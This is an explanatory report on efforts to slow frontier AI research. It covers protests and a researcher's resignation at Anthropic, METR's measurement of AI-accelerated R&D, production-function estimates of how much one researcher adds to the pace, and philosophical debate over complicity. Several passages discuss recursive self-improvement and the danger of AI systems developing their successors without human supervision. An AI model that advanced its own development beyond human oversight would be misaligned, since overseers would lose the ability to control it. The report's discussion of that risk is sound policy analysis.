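# Slowing AI research: what regulation, protest and persuasion can do

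## What is being sped up, and who is trying to slow it

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) now moves fast enough that some of the people who do it want it slowed. They fear that companies will build systems nobody understands or controls, and that each gain in ability brings this closer. Efforts to slow the research include draft laws, agreements between companies, pickets, resignations and appeals to researchers. People who share the fear disagree about which of these can work, and others think slowing the research would be useless or harmful.

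Shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Critics alarmed by what the company is building disagreed over who could stop it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, stood with protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. "The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action," he told the news agency AFP in an interview published in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). A second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the doors. Its co-founder Guido Reichstadter said that collective action could end AI development, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. David Krueger, of the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, doubted that the demonstrations would have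 much influence on the employees inside, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

### The inputs to AI progress

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work on making them safe. The two sometimes overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Most of the worry concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies build. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be unremarkable now.

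Training a frontier model begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon worked on this stage for three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for a few months at Anthropic. Developers usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Both stages require compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Researchers also need compute for experiments, because they test most new ideas at small scale before committing a full training run to them.

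The researchers mainly contribute better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. The effects of compute and algorithmic efficiency roughly multiply.

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company triples its computing power in a year and its methods become twice as efficient, it can train as though it had six times its original compute. Multiplying the two gains is a simplification, because finding better methods takes experiments, which use compute. But it explains why limiting only chips, or losing only researchers, need not stop progress.

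AI research needs money for chips and salaries, and the models now earn a good deal of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. More revenue buys more compute, which yields better models, which bring in more revenue. Anyone trying to slow the field has to overcome this loop as well as the curiosity and ambition of the people in it.

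The newest input is AI itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first wrote their code by hand, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then had agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) write and edit whole files. Agents now also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said Claude led about zero per cent of the model-building process at the start of 2026, 3 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and whether a model "leads" a piece of work is partly a matter of judgement.

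### Recursive self-improvement

If that share kept rising, it would eventually lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said again in November that models cannot build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he thought they might be able to soon.

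The fear is that AI progress will compound, because a model that speeds up research brings forward a better model, which speeds up research more. The pace keeps rising if each new model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. If it doesn't, or if some input such as experiment compute runs short, the loop produces a burst of progress and then levels off. Coxon expects the pace to keep rising, and told AFP that this could compress decades of AI research into months. Anthropic and its critics agree that letting AI systems design their next generations without supervision would not be safe; IBTimes UK noted that the company's own share prospectus acknowledged this.

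Many people use the term RSI more loosely. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* describes it as a training method that nearly every leading laboratory probably uses already. A ban on RSI in the strict sense would forbid something that has not yet happened and leave current practice alone, whereas a ban in the loose sense would forbid the way the companies now work and so would meet more resistance. This report uses RSI in the strict sense and calls the current practice "AI-assisted research".

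### How fast the field is moving

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to a passage of the report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

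The estimate uses an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. There is therefore decent evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it has sped up across the industry.

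METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported. Training compute still affects how fast the models improve; METR's claim is only about why progress accelerated. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the final one.

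Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Some larger figures measure how much employees produce rather than how fast the models improve. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the models improve perhaps twice as fast. Employees may be overrating themselves, which would explain some of the gap. But some of it is probably real, since a person who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for experiments to run and for a share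 of the company's chips. A large change in one input can make a much smaller change in the pace, and this also applies to attempts to slow the pace by taking an input away.

### Three senses of slowing

"Slowing AI" can mean several things, and arguments about whether it is possible often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay that asked why people afraid of AI had given so little thought to delaying it, separated three:

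- less progress in general, as would happen if funding for AI declined;
- a shift of effort from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems towards other work, as when people and money leave very large models for different projects;
- a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which might mean for ever if the thing turned out to be intrinsically unsafe.

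A measure can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A crash in AI investment would slow progress in general, but it would also cut funding for safety research and wouldn't rule out any dangerous work. A researcher who moves from pre-training to safety work has shifted effort, perhaps with no detectable effect on overall speed. A ban on RSI in the strict sense would halt a category of work, but if AI-assisted research stayed legal, general progress could keep accelerating up to the point where the ban applied.

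Real measures tend to be mixed. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). This is a small cut in general progress. It was a more substantial shift of effort while it lasted, because the company moved staff to security work, where it says they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It resembles a halt pending proof of safety only in that Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own safety and security by January.

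Grace also complained, while allowing that she might be unfair, that people treat every force as having either no effect or total effect. They count a delay as no delay if it cannot last forever, and call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. Slowing is better understood as any reduction in the speed of capabilities research, from a small delay to a full stop. One can then ask how much each measure slows research, for how long, and which work it affects.

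### The questions and the camps

People disagree about whether it matters if one researcher stays or leaves, when hundreds of others have similar skills and the company can hire again. They also disagree about whether a law can effectively restrict work that happens inside private data centres and could move abroad, whether pickets or one-to-one arguments with researchers change anyone's decisions, and what is left to try if no binding national law arrives. Their answers depend a good deal on which of four broad camps they belong to, though many belong to more than one.

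Those who want a legal halt think that competition will defeat any restraint the state does not enforce. *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* (UA.News) reports that Sydney von Arx, of the campaign Ban RSI, called for a global ban at the November rally. The cause has some unlikely allies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that Coxon would share an event with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. Others want the government to be able to slow AI but are not yet asking it to do so. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter taking this position from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

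Others want researchers to quit, or at least to refuse the most dangerous work, because nothing gets built without them. During a hunger strike in 2025, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees" to stop at once (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Coxon belongs partly in this group. His resignation statement, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, ended by asking researchers at the laboratories to think about what they were about to set off.

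A third group wants safety work done inside the companies because it believes powerful AI is coming and careful people should be among those who build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also favors some slowing, and wants the law eventually to require a longer waiting period than the one his company, Anthropic, has adopted. Coxon objects that the people at Anthropic understand the stakes and race anyway, because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

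Finally, some people think slowing AI research would be futile or harmful. Those who call it futile argue that if one laboratory or country stops, another will carry on. One objection Grace collected is that pressure from safety advocates works best on the developers who listen to them, so it would hold back the United States and the more careful companies and let reckless developers take the lead. Delay would also hurt people if advanced AI would cure diseases or reduce other dangers to humanity, and Amodei himself entered the field hoping to improve medicine. Accelerationists, who think the benefits outweigh the risks, would deal with those risks by giving more people access to powerful models. Some of AI's boosters see the alarm as a campaign for rules that would favour the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Jensen Huang, chief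 executive of the chipmaker Nvidia when Coxon resigned, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

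## How much one researcher adds to the pace

When Coxon resigned and asked his former colleagues to think about what they were doing, he took one person's work out of the field and hoped to remove more. How much that slows the research depends on how far the pace rests on people rather than chips, and on how easily a company can find someone else. Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. A simple one for AI research is

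pace = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

Pace is the speed at which research improves AI methods, L is the number of researchers, and K is the compute they have for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pace depends on the number of researchers. If a is 0.3, having 1 per cent more researchers raises the pace by about 0.3 per cent. A stands for everything else that affects the pace, such as the quality of the software tools and how hard the remaining problems are. Doubling both researchers and compute doubles the pace. Doubling only the researchers less than doubles it, because they have to share the same chips.

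The formula leaves out the growth of physical compute, which makes models more capable even when methods don't improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold to 10-fold a year, while the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. At the 3-fold rate, methods and chips contribute about equally to the growth of effective compute, so a 10 per cent fall in the pace of research would slow that growth by only about 5 per cent.

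### The weight of labour

If this function is right, a company that wants the most research for its money will spend a fraction *a* of its budget on researchers and the rest on compute, so outsiders can estimate *a* from spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That estimate is the main reason to start with a value near 0.3. The share may have changed since. Staff at the frontier companies grew two- to three-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, a little more slowly than the stock of chips, but chips also became cheaper relative to their performance.

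A harder problem is that the formula assumes a moderate ability to substitute compute for people. Economists measure this ability with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula above. A laboratory short of people can make do with more chips if σ is well above 1, but if σ is near 0 it needs the two in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs drivers and lorries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used σ = 1 for scientists and compute, then tested whether the data fitted a higher or lower value.

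The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI companies, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced two opposite results. It used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay. The first model put σ at 2.58, which means compute could readily substitute for people. The second assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, so experiments cost more as the models grow. It put σ at −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which means people and experiments were close to perfect complements.

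Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts did not separate researchers from other staff. The estimates also rest on the assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Using the wrong fraction would matter little, but both estimates could be wrong if the true fraction changed much over time.

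The choice between σ = 1 and σ = 2.58 makes almost no difference when one researcher leaves, but it begins to matter when many do. If labour starts with a weight of 0.3 and half the researchers leave, the pace falls by about 19 per cent with σ at 1 and by about 16 per cent with σ at 2.58. With σ at 0, the pace falls by half if people are the scarce input, and may not fall at all if experiments are. The work on compute bottlenecks therefore suggests that a is low in a laboratory short of chips, high in one short of good researchers, and liable to change as either becomes scarcer. Values of 0.3 and 0.6 are both reasonable to try.

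### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 equally productive people do capabilities research at the frontier and that a is 0.3. If one person leaves and is not replaced, and compute stays the same, the pace falls to (2,999 / 3,000)^0.3 of its former level, a drop of about 0.01 per cent. Over five years, or about 44,000 hours, this adds up to a delay of about four hours.

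With a = 0.3, if 5 per cent of researchers leave, or 150 people, the pace falls by about 1.5 per cent, and five years' worth of progress takes about four weeks longer. If half leave, the pace falls by about 19 per cent, and the same progress takes roughly fourteen months longer. With a = 0.6, losing half the researchers cuts the pace by about 34 per cent and adds more than two and a half years. To halve the pace, about 90 per cent of researchers would have to leave if a is 0.3, or 69 per cent if it is 0.6.

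Since a cannot exceed 1, the loss of one person from a field of 3,000 equally productive researchers can slow progress by at most one part in 3,000, or about fifteen hours in five years. Whitfill and Wu's model includes two further effects that would make the slowdown smaller. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so losing one removes less than a full share of the field's research. And if good ideas get harder to find as methods improve, a field that has slowed down still has easier ideas left to find, so it recovers some of the lost progress.

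These figures assume that the company replaces no one who leaves. Let r be the replacement rate, the share of lost work that equally able new hires make up. If a fraction d of the researchers leave, the workforce shrinks by d × (1 − r) instead of d. The table gives the fall in pace for three values of r.

| Who leaves | a | No replacement | Half replaced | Nine in ten replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
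| One of 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 5 per cent | 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| Half | 0.3 | 19% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Half | 0.6 | 34% | 16% | 3% |

If nine in ten researchers who leave are replaced, a single resignation delays the field by less than half an hour over five years. The replacement rate, r, can also account for time lost in hiring. If a post stays empty for six months out of five years and an equally good person then fills it, r is 0.9.

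It would be a mistake to apply the same r to every row. A company that can find one good substitute within weeks may not find 1,500 at any price, so r probably falls as the number of leavers grows, and a mass departure would do more damage than its size alone suggests. It also matters where the substitute comes from. When Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a researcher and the field lost nobody. For the field as a whole, a newcomer counts as a replacement only if he or she would otherwise have been doing something other than frontier research. (Whether a high r excuses the person who stays is a moral question, which the arithmetic does not settle.)

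### Are researchers interchangeable?

The calculation treats all 3,000 people as contributing equally. The classic evidence for this comes from discoveries that several people made independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 such cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two scientists had reached the same result in 179 of them, and three or more had in the rest. Merton inferred that once the groundwork exists, a discovery is likely to come whether or not a given person makes it. But a catalogue of repeated discoveries cannot show how many discoveries nobody repeated, and it is little guide to how long the world would have waited for the second person. Merton still allowed for genius. He found that Lord Kelvin had shared at least 32 discoveries with others, but that it had taken about 30 other scientists to match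 him.

The queue of applicants also suggests a high replacement rate. Companies whose staff doubles or triples in a year can find and train newcomers. The strength of this evidence depends on what limits their hiring. If a company has a fixed number of posts and more good applicants than it can take, it can fill a vacancy with someone it would otherwise have turned away. If it already hires every sufficiently good person it can find, it would have hired the next person anyway, so a resignation leaves it with one fewer researcher. Junior posts are probably closer to the first case, and the most senior research posts to the second.

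Pay supports that guess. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times's *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (2025) reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Companies do not offer that much for someone they could easily replace. Still, a star adds less to the field than such offers suggest, because Meta also gains from a rival not having the researcher, and that gain does not raise the overall pace.

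Unexpected deaths provide better evidence of what happens when a leading scientist disappears. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career with similar coauthors of stars who lived. After a death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. If a star had fifty coauthors, they would together lose the equivalent of two and a half to four coauthors' work, in addition to the star's own research.

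A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), complicates this. It followed whole subfields after the early deaths of 452 star scientists. Collaborators published less in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more there, and an unusual share of their new papers became highly cited. Some of these outsiders took the subfield in a new direction. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader in the star's own subfield.

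Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger and crueller disruption, the Nazi government's dismissal, from 1933, of about 15 per cent of the researchers at German universities, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry. Some departments were hit hard and others barely touched. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in the hard-hit departments with those in the others. He found no sign that losing colleagues, even excellent ones, had made those who stayed less productive. The dismissals did harm doctoral students, however. His *Quality Matters* (2010) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of a mathematics faculty made a doctoral student 10 percentage points more likely to become a full professor.

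*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings on German science departments. When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and was still lower decades later. When Allied bombing destroyed 10 per cent of its buildings, output fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. Dismissing star scientists did particular harm because they had attracted other good scientists. These results suggest that even a strong institution may not quickly replace the people it loses. But they apply to departments, and many of the scientists Germany dismissed went on working in Britain and the United States, so world science lost less than German science did.

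All this evidence comes from academic science, where results are public and other researchers can continue a dead scientist's work from his papers. Know-how at the AI companies is mostly secret, which should make top researchers harder to replace, though their colleagues can still read their code. Compute also matters much more at these companies than it did in a 1930s mathematics department. The companies may have better evidence. According to thezvi, the data that Anthropic showed METR included records crediting progress to particular members of staff, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of what METR had seen.

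The example can account for unequal talent by counting one person as many. If someone as productive as fifty average researchers left and was not replaced, the field would slow by about 0.5 per cent, or nine days over five years. The effect could be larger if the person's ideas raise A, the productivity of everyone else. A researcher whose methods make the whole field 1 per cent faster adds about eighteen days of progress over the same period, and the fifteen-hour limit does not apply to this effect. Few of the 3,000 can have this much influence, and if a few are far above the average, most of the others must be below it. Four hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a typical researcher.

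### What automation has done to the pace so far

So far L has counted only people. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent between February and August 2026, but this can't be converted into a number of researchers the company no longer needs. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude.

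Anthropic's safety policy contains a more useful yardstick for the effect on pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and the trend likely to produce further acceleration. The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration, so it had found no sustained doubling.

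METR had access to the unredacted version of that report and thought Anthropic had been too cautious in public. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

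By then METR had published its own estimate for October, the roughly two-fold speed-up described earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7, given when it released Haiku 5.5, was lower because it left out newer models that the company had not yet released. METR also warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any speed-up measured against that period look larger. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that it found a smaller speed-up across all developers' models either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

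METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, partly because other possible causes fit the timing poorly. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarizes the argument that a burst of hiring, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in more than one way.

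The production function helps explain the gap between the productivity gains employees report and how fast the models improve. Suppose AI makes each researcher twelve times as productive, as the staff polls suggested. With a = 0.3, the pace rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1, very close to METR's figure. The match proves little, since METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic likewise says the eight-fold rise in its code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated that the rise still implied more than a doubling of each researcher's output under every model he tried, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him. If the true gain were three-fold, a would have to be about 0.63 to double the pace. The same speed-up could therefore come from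 a large boost to researchers who add little to the pace or a modest boost to researchers who add a good deal, so we cannot infer from it how much a resignation would slow research.

Whether human researchers can eventually stop mattering to the pace of AI research depends partly on whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it can only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they put the actual figure since coding agents arrived at around 9 per cent and rising. On that estimate, continued acceleration still needed ever more researchers or compute. They called the calculation tentative, and they made it in September, before METR's report.

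### Less leverage or more

Automation can shrink or enlarge one person's influence on the pace of research, depending on what the AI does. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can do a researcher's whole job, and add such systems to the number of researchers. If 3,000 people work beside AI systems equivalent to another 9,000, and a is still 0.3, one resignation slows the field by 0.0025 per cent, which reduces the four hours to one.

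If the AI instead makes each person more productive but cannot work without one, all 3,000 people are still needed. One departure still reduces the pace by 0.01 per cent, a loss of four hours, and at a doubled pace those four hours contain as much progress as eight did before. This is closer to what METR found in October. Staff told it that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, with signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

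A third possibility is that AI takes over most tasks and leaves a few that only people can do, such as choosing which problems to pursue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. As AI gets better, the share of tasks that need a human shrinks. If 300 people now do all the human work, and that work still has a weight of 0.3, each departure slows the pace by 0.1 per cent. That is a delay of nearly two days in five years, ten times as much as before. If the weight has fallen to 0.03, the delay is four hours again.

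In all these cases, the effect of one departure is roughly the weight of human work divided by the number of people who do it. As AI takes over more of the work, those who remain gain leverage only if the headcount falls faster than the weight. Up to 2025, at least, headcounts at the frontier companies were rising quickly, which by itself reduces each person's share. A smaller workforce would probably give more leverage to the few whose judgement the AI systems still depend on, especially if they are hard to replace, and less to everyone whose work those systems can do. Once AI can do the remaining human tasks as well and as cheaply, the weight of human work reaches zero, and a resignation no longer slows research by taking labour away.

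## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

If a company can refill nine in ten of the posts its researchers leave, a researcher who fears the technology can justify staying on the grounds that the work will go ahead anyway. Companies use the same argument to justify carrying on while their rivals do, and governments use it to justify not restraining their own companies while other countries press ahead. But a vacancy at a laboratory draws applicants whatever the last person's reasons for leaving, whereas a rival company or government can base its decision on what it expects the others to do.

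### George the chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a choice much like the one facing an AI researcher with doubts about the work. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The chemist tells him that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to someone without George's scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

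Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They would tell George to take the job, and would think the answer obvious. Williams thought many people would wonder whether taking it could be right at all. He complained that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), notes for an ethics course, calls the doctrine he rejected "negative responsibility". Under that doctrine, George is partly to blame if he refuses and a keener chemist speeds up the weapons' development.

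"Someone else would do it" therefore conflates two claims. The first, about consequences, is that the world will be no worse if George takes the job. The second, about complicity, is that for this reason George does nothing wrong by taking part. A person can accept the first claim and still think that George should have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, sided with the utilitarians on complicity but thought people accept the claim about consequences too easily. His main example was a weapons scientist who wishes his country would not do such research but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he refused. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since someone else would take the job.

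Some people who use the excuse mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered them with a story about a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so a week later each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one. But the villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each person who adds to it is responsible for a share, even if the share is too small to notice. He called this the principle of divisibility.

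The pace of AI research is a matter of degree, so the principle applies to it. A catastrophe is more like an election, where a single vote matters only if it changes the result. But nobody knows where the tipping point for AI is, so even a small contribution has a small chance of being decisive.

A small chance can matter a lot when the stakes are this high. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year before AI becomes dangerous lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one percentage point. If one person left a field of 3,000 and was not replaced, that might delay the field by about four hours. On these assumptions, their departure would save about 37,000 lives in expectation, or about 3,700 if companies replace nine in ten of those who leave. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure common diseases could use the same calculation to estimate how many lives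 the delay would lose.

The weapons scientist makes a stronger claim, that his refusal would change nothing. Glover replied that the scientist was ignoring the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, he would have to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubted that anyone could keep such dishonesty to one part of his life.

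Small effects can also grow by leading other people to act the same way. Glover compared this to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying lowers confidence and drives away more buyers. One researcher's refusal may likewise make the next refusal easier, though Glover admitted that it is hard to say where such a spiral begins or how fast it grows.

Williams thought side effects of this kind were too weak to change the answer in George's case, because George was not well known enough to set an example. A junior engineer who quietly turns down an AI company is in much the same position. Coxon's position was different because newspapers in several countries reported his resignation. Glover conceded that the side effects could sometimes favour taking the job, as they might for a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects.

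The two philosophers disagreed more deeply about complicity. Glover discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which the novelist said that a lie might enter the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admired people who live by this principle but rejected the principle itself. He argued that someone who refuses to take part in a wrong while others suffer for his refusal is thinking too much about his own virtue. He also argued that the principle assumes doing harm is worse than letting it happen, which he doubted. Williams had already replied that the charge of self-indulgence adds no new reason to the debate and only invites a person to look at his own feelings as a utilitarian would.

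### What this means for a job offer

If only consequences count, someone offered a job at a frontier AI company should compare how the work would go if they took the job with how it would go if the next candidate did. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which has advised many people who worry about AI, finds the replaceability argument weak in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024). A company that offers someone a job has some reason to think they will do it better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they will probably do more harm. 80,000 Hours also takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the companies are short of talent, and that hiring one more researcher therefore increases the amount of work done.

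An AI researcher might borrow one of George's arguments, that the next person would be more zealous. But AI companies select for results. A worried researcher who works as well as the next candidate doesn't reduce the harm, and one who deliberately works slowly takes on the life of deception that Glover warned about.

Replaceability also weakens the case for joining an AI company to do good. If a company can easily replace its capabilities researchers, it may be able to replace its safety researchers too, and then much of their good work would have happened without them. Anyone who claims to be replaceable only in the harm they do needs a reason for the difference. A shortage of qualified safety researchers could be one. 80,000 Hours notes that companies can find it very hard to fill some safety roles, which take a lot of skill, sometimes years of experience, and a good understanding of the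 risks.

If complicity matters in itself, a job should be judged by the work it involves, even if someone else would take it. On this view, someone who thinks the next model could kill people can hardly justify helping to pre-train it. Testing the model for dangerous abilities is easier to defend, though the tester still helps a company that he may think should not be building it. 80,000 Hours also gives some weight to complicity, and sees a strong common-sense case against doing work that one believes is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it.

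### Joining to make the work safer

The best argument for joining an AI company is that some safety work goes better inside one. 80,000 Hours says the advantages include stronger models, more compute, more information and stronger collaborators. It recommends considering roles in safety research, in information security, and in designing a company's rules for releasing its models. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds progress towards AI that would transform the world, but it allows exceptions. It thinks that building larger models speeds progress the most, and that fine-tuning finished models and building applications speed it less.

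Safety work can also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models easier to control by training them on people's judgements of their answers, arguably accelerated the whole field. It guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk on balance, but notes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an unusually frank account of such a choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, even though he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

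Carlsmith gave two reasons for joining Anthropic anyway. He thought the company did more good than harm in expectation, because he felt worse about the future when he imagined the AI industry without it, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought his own job could be worth doing even if the company was harmful on balance, and he knew people doing good safety work at institutions he trusted less. This second reason depends on the effects of one person's work, so it justifies a safety researcher's job much better than a job in pre-training.

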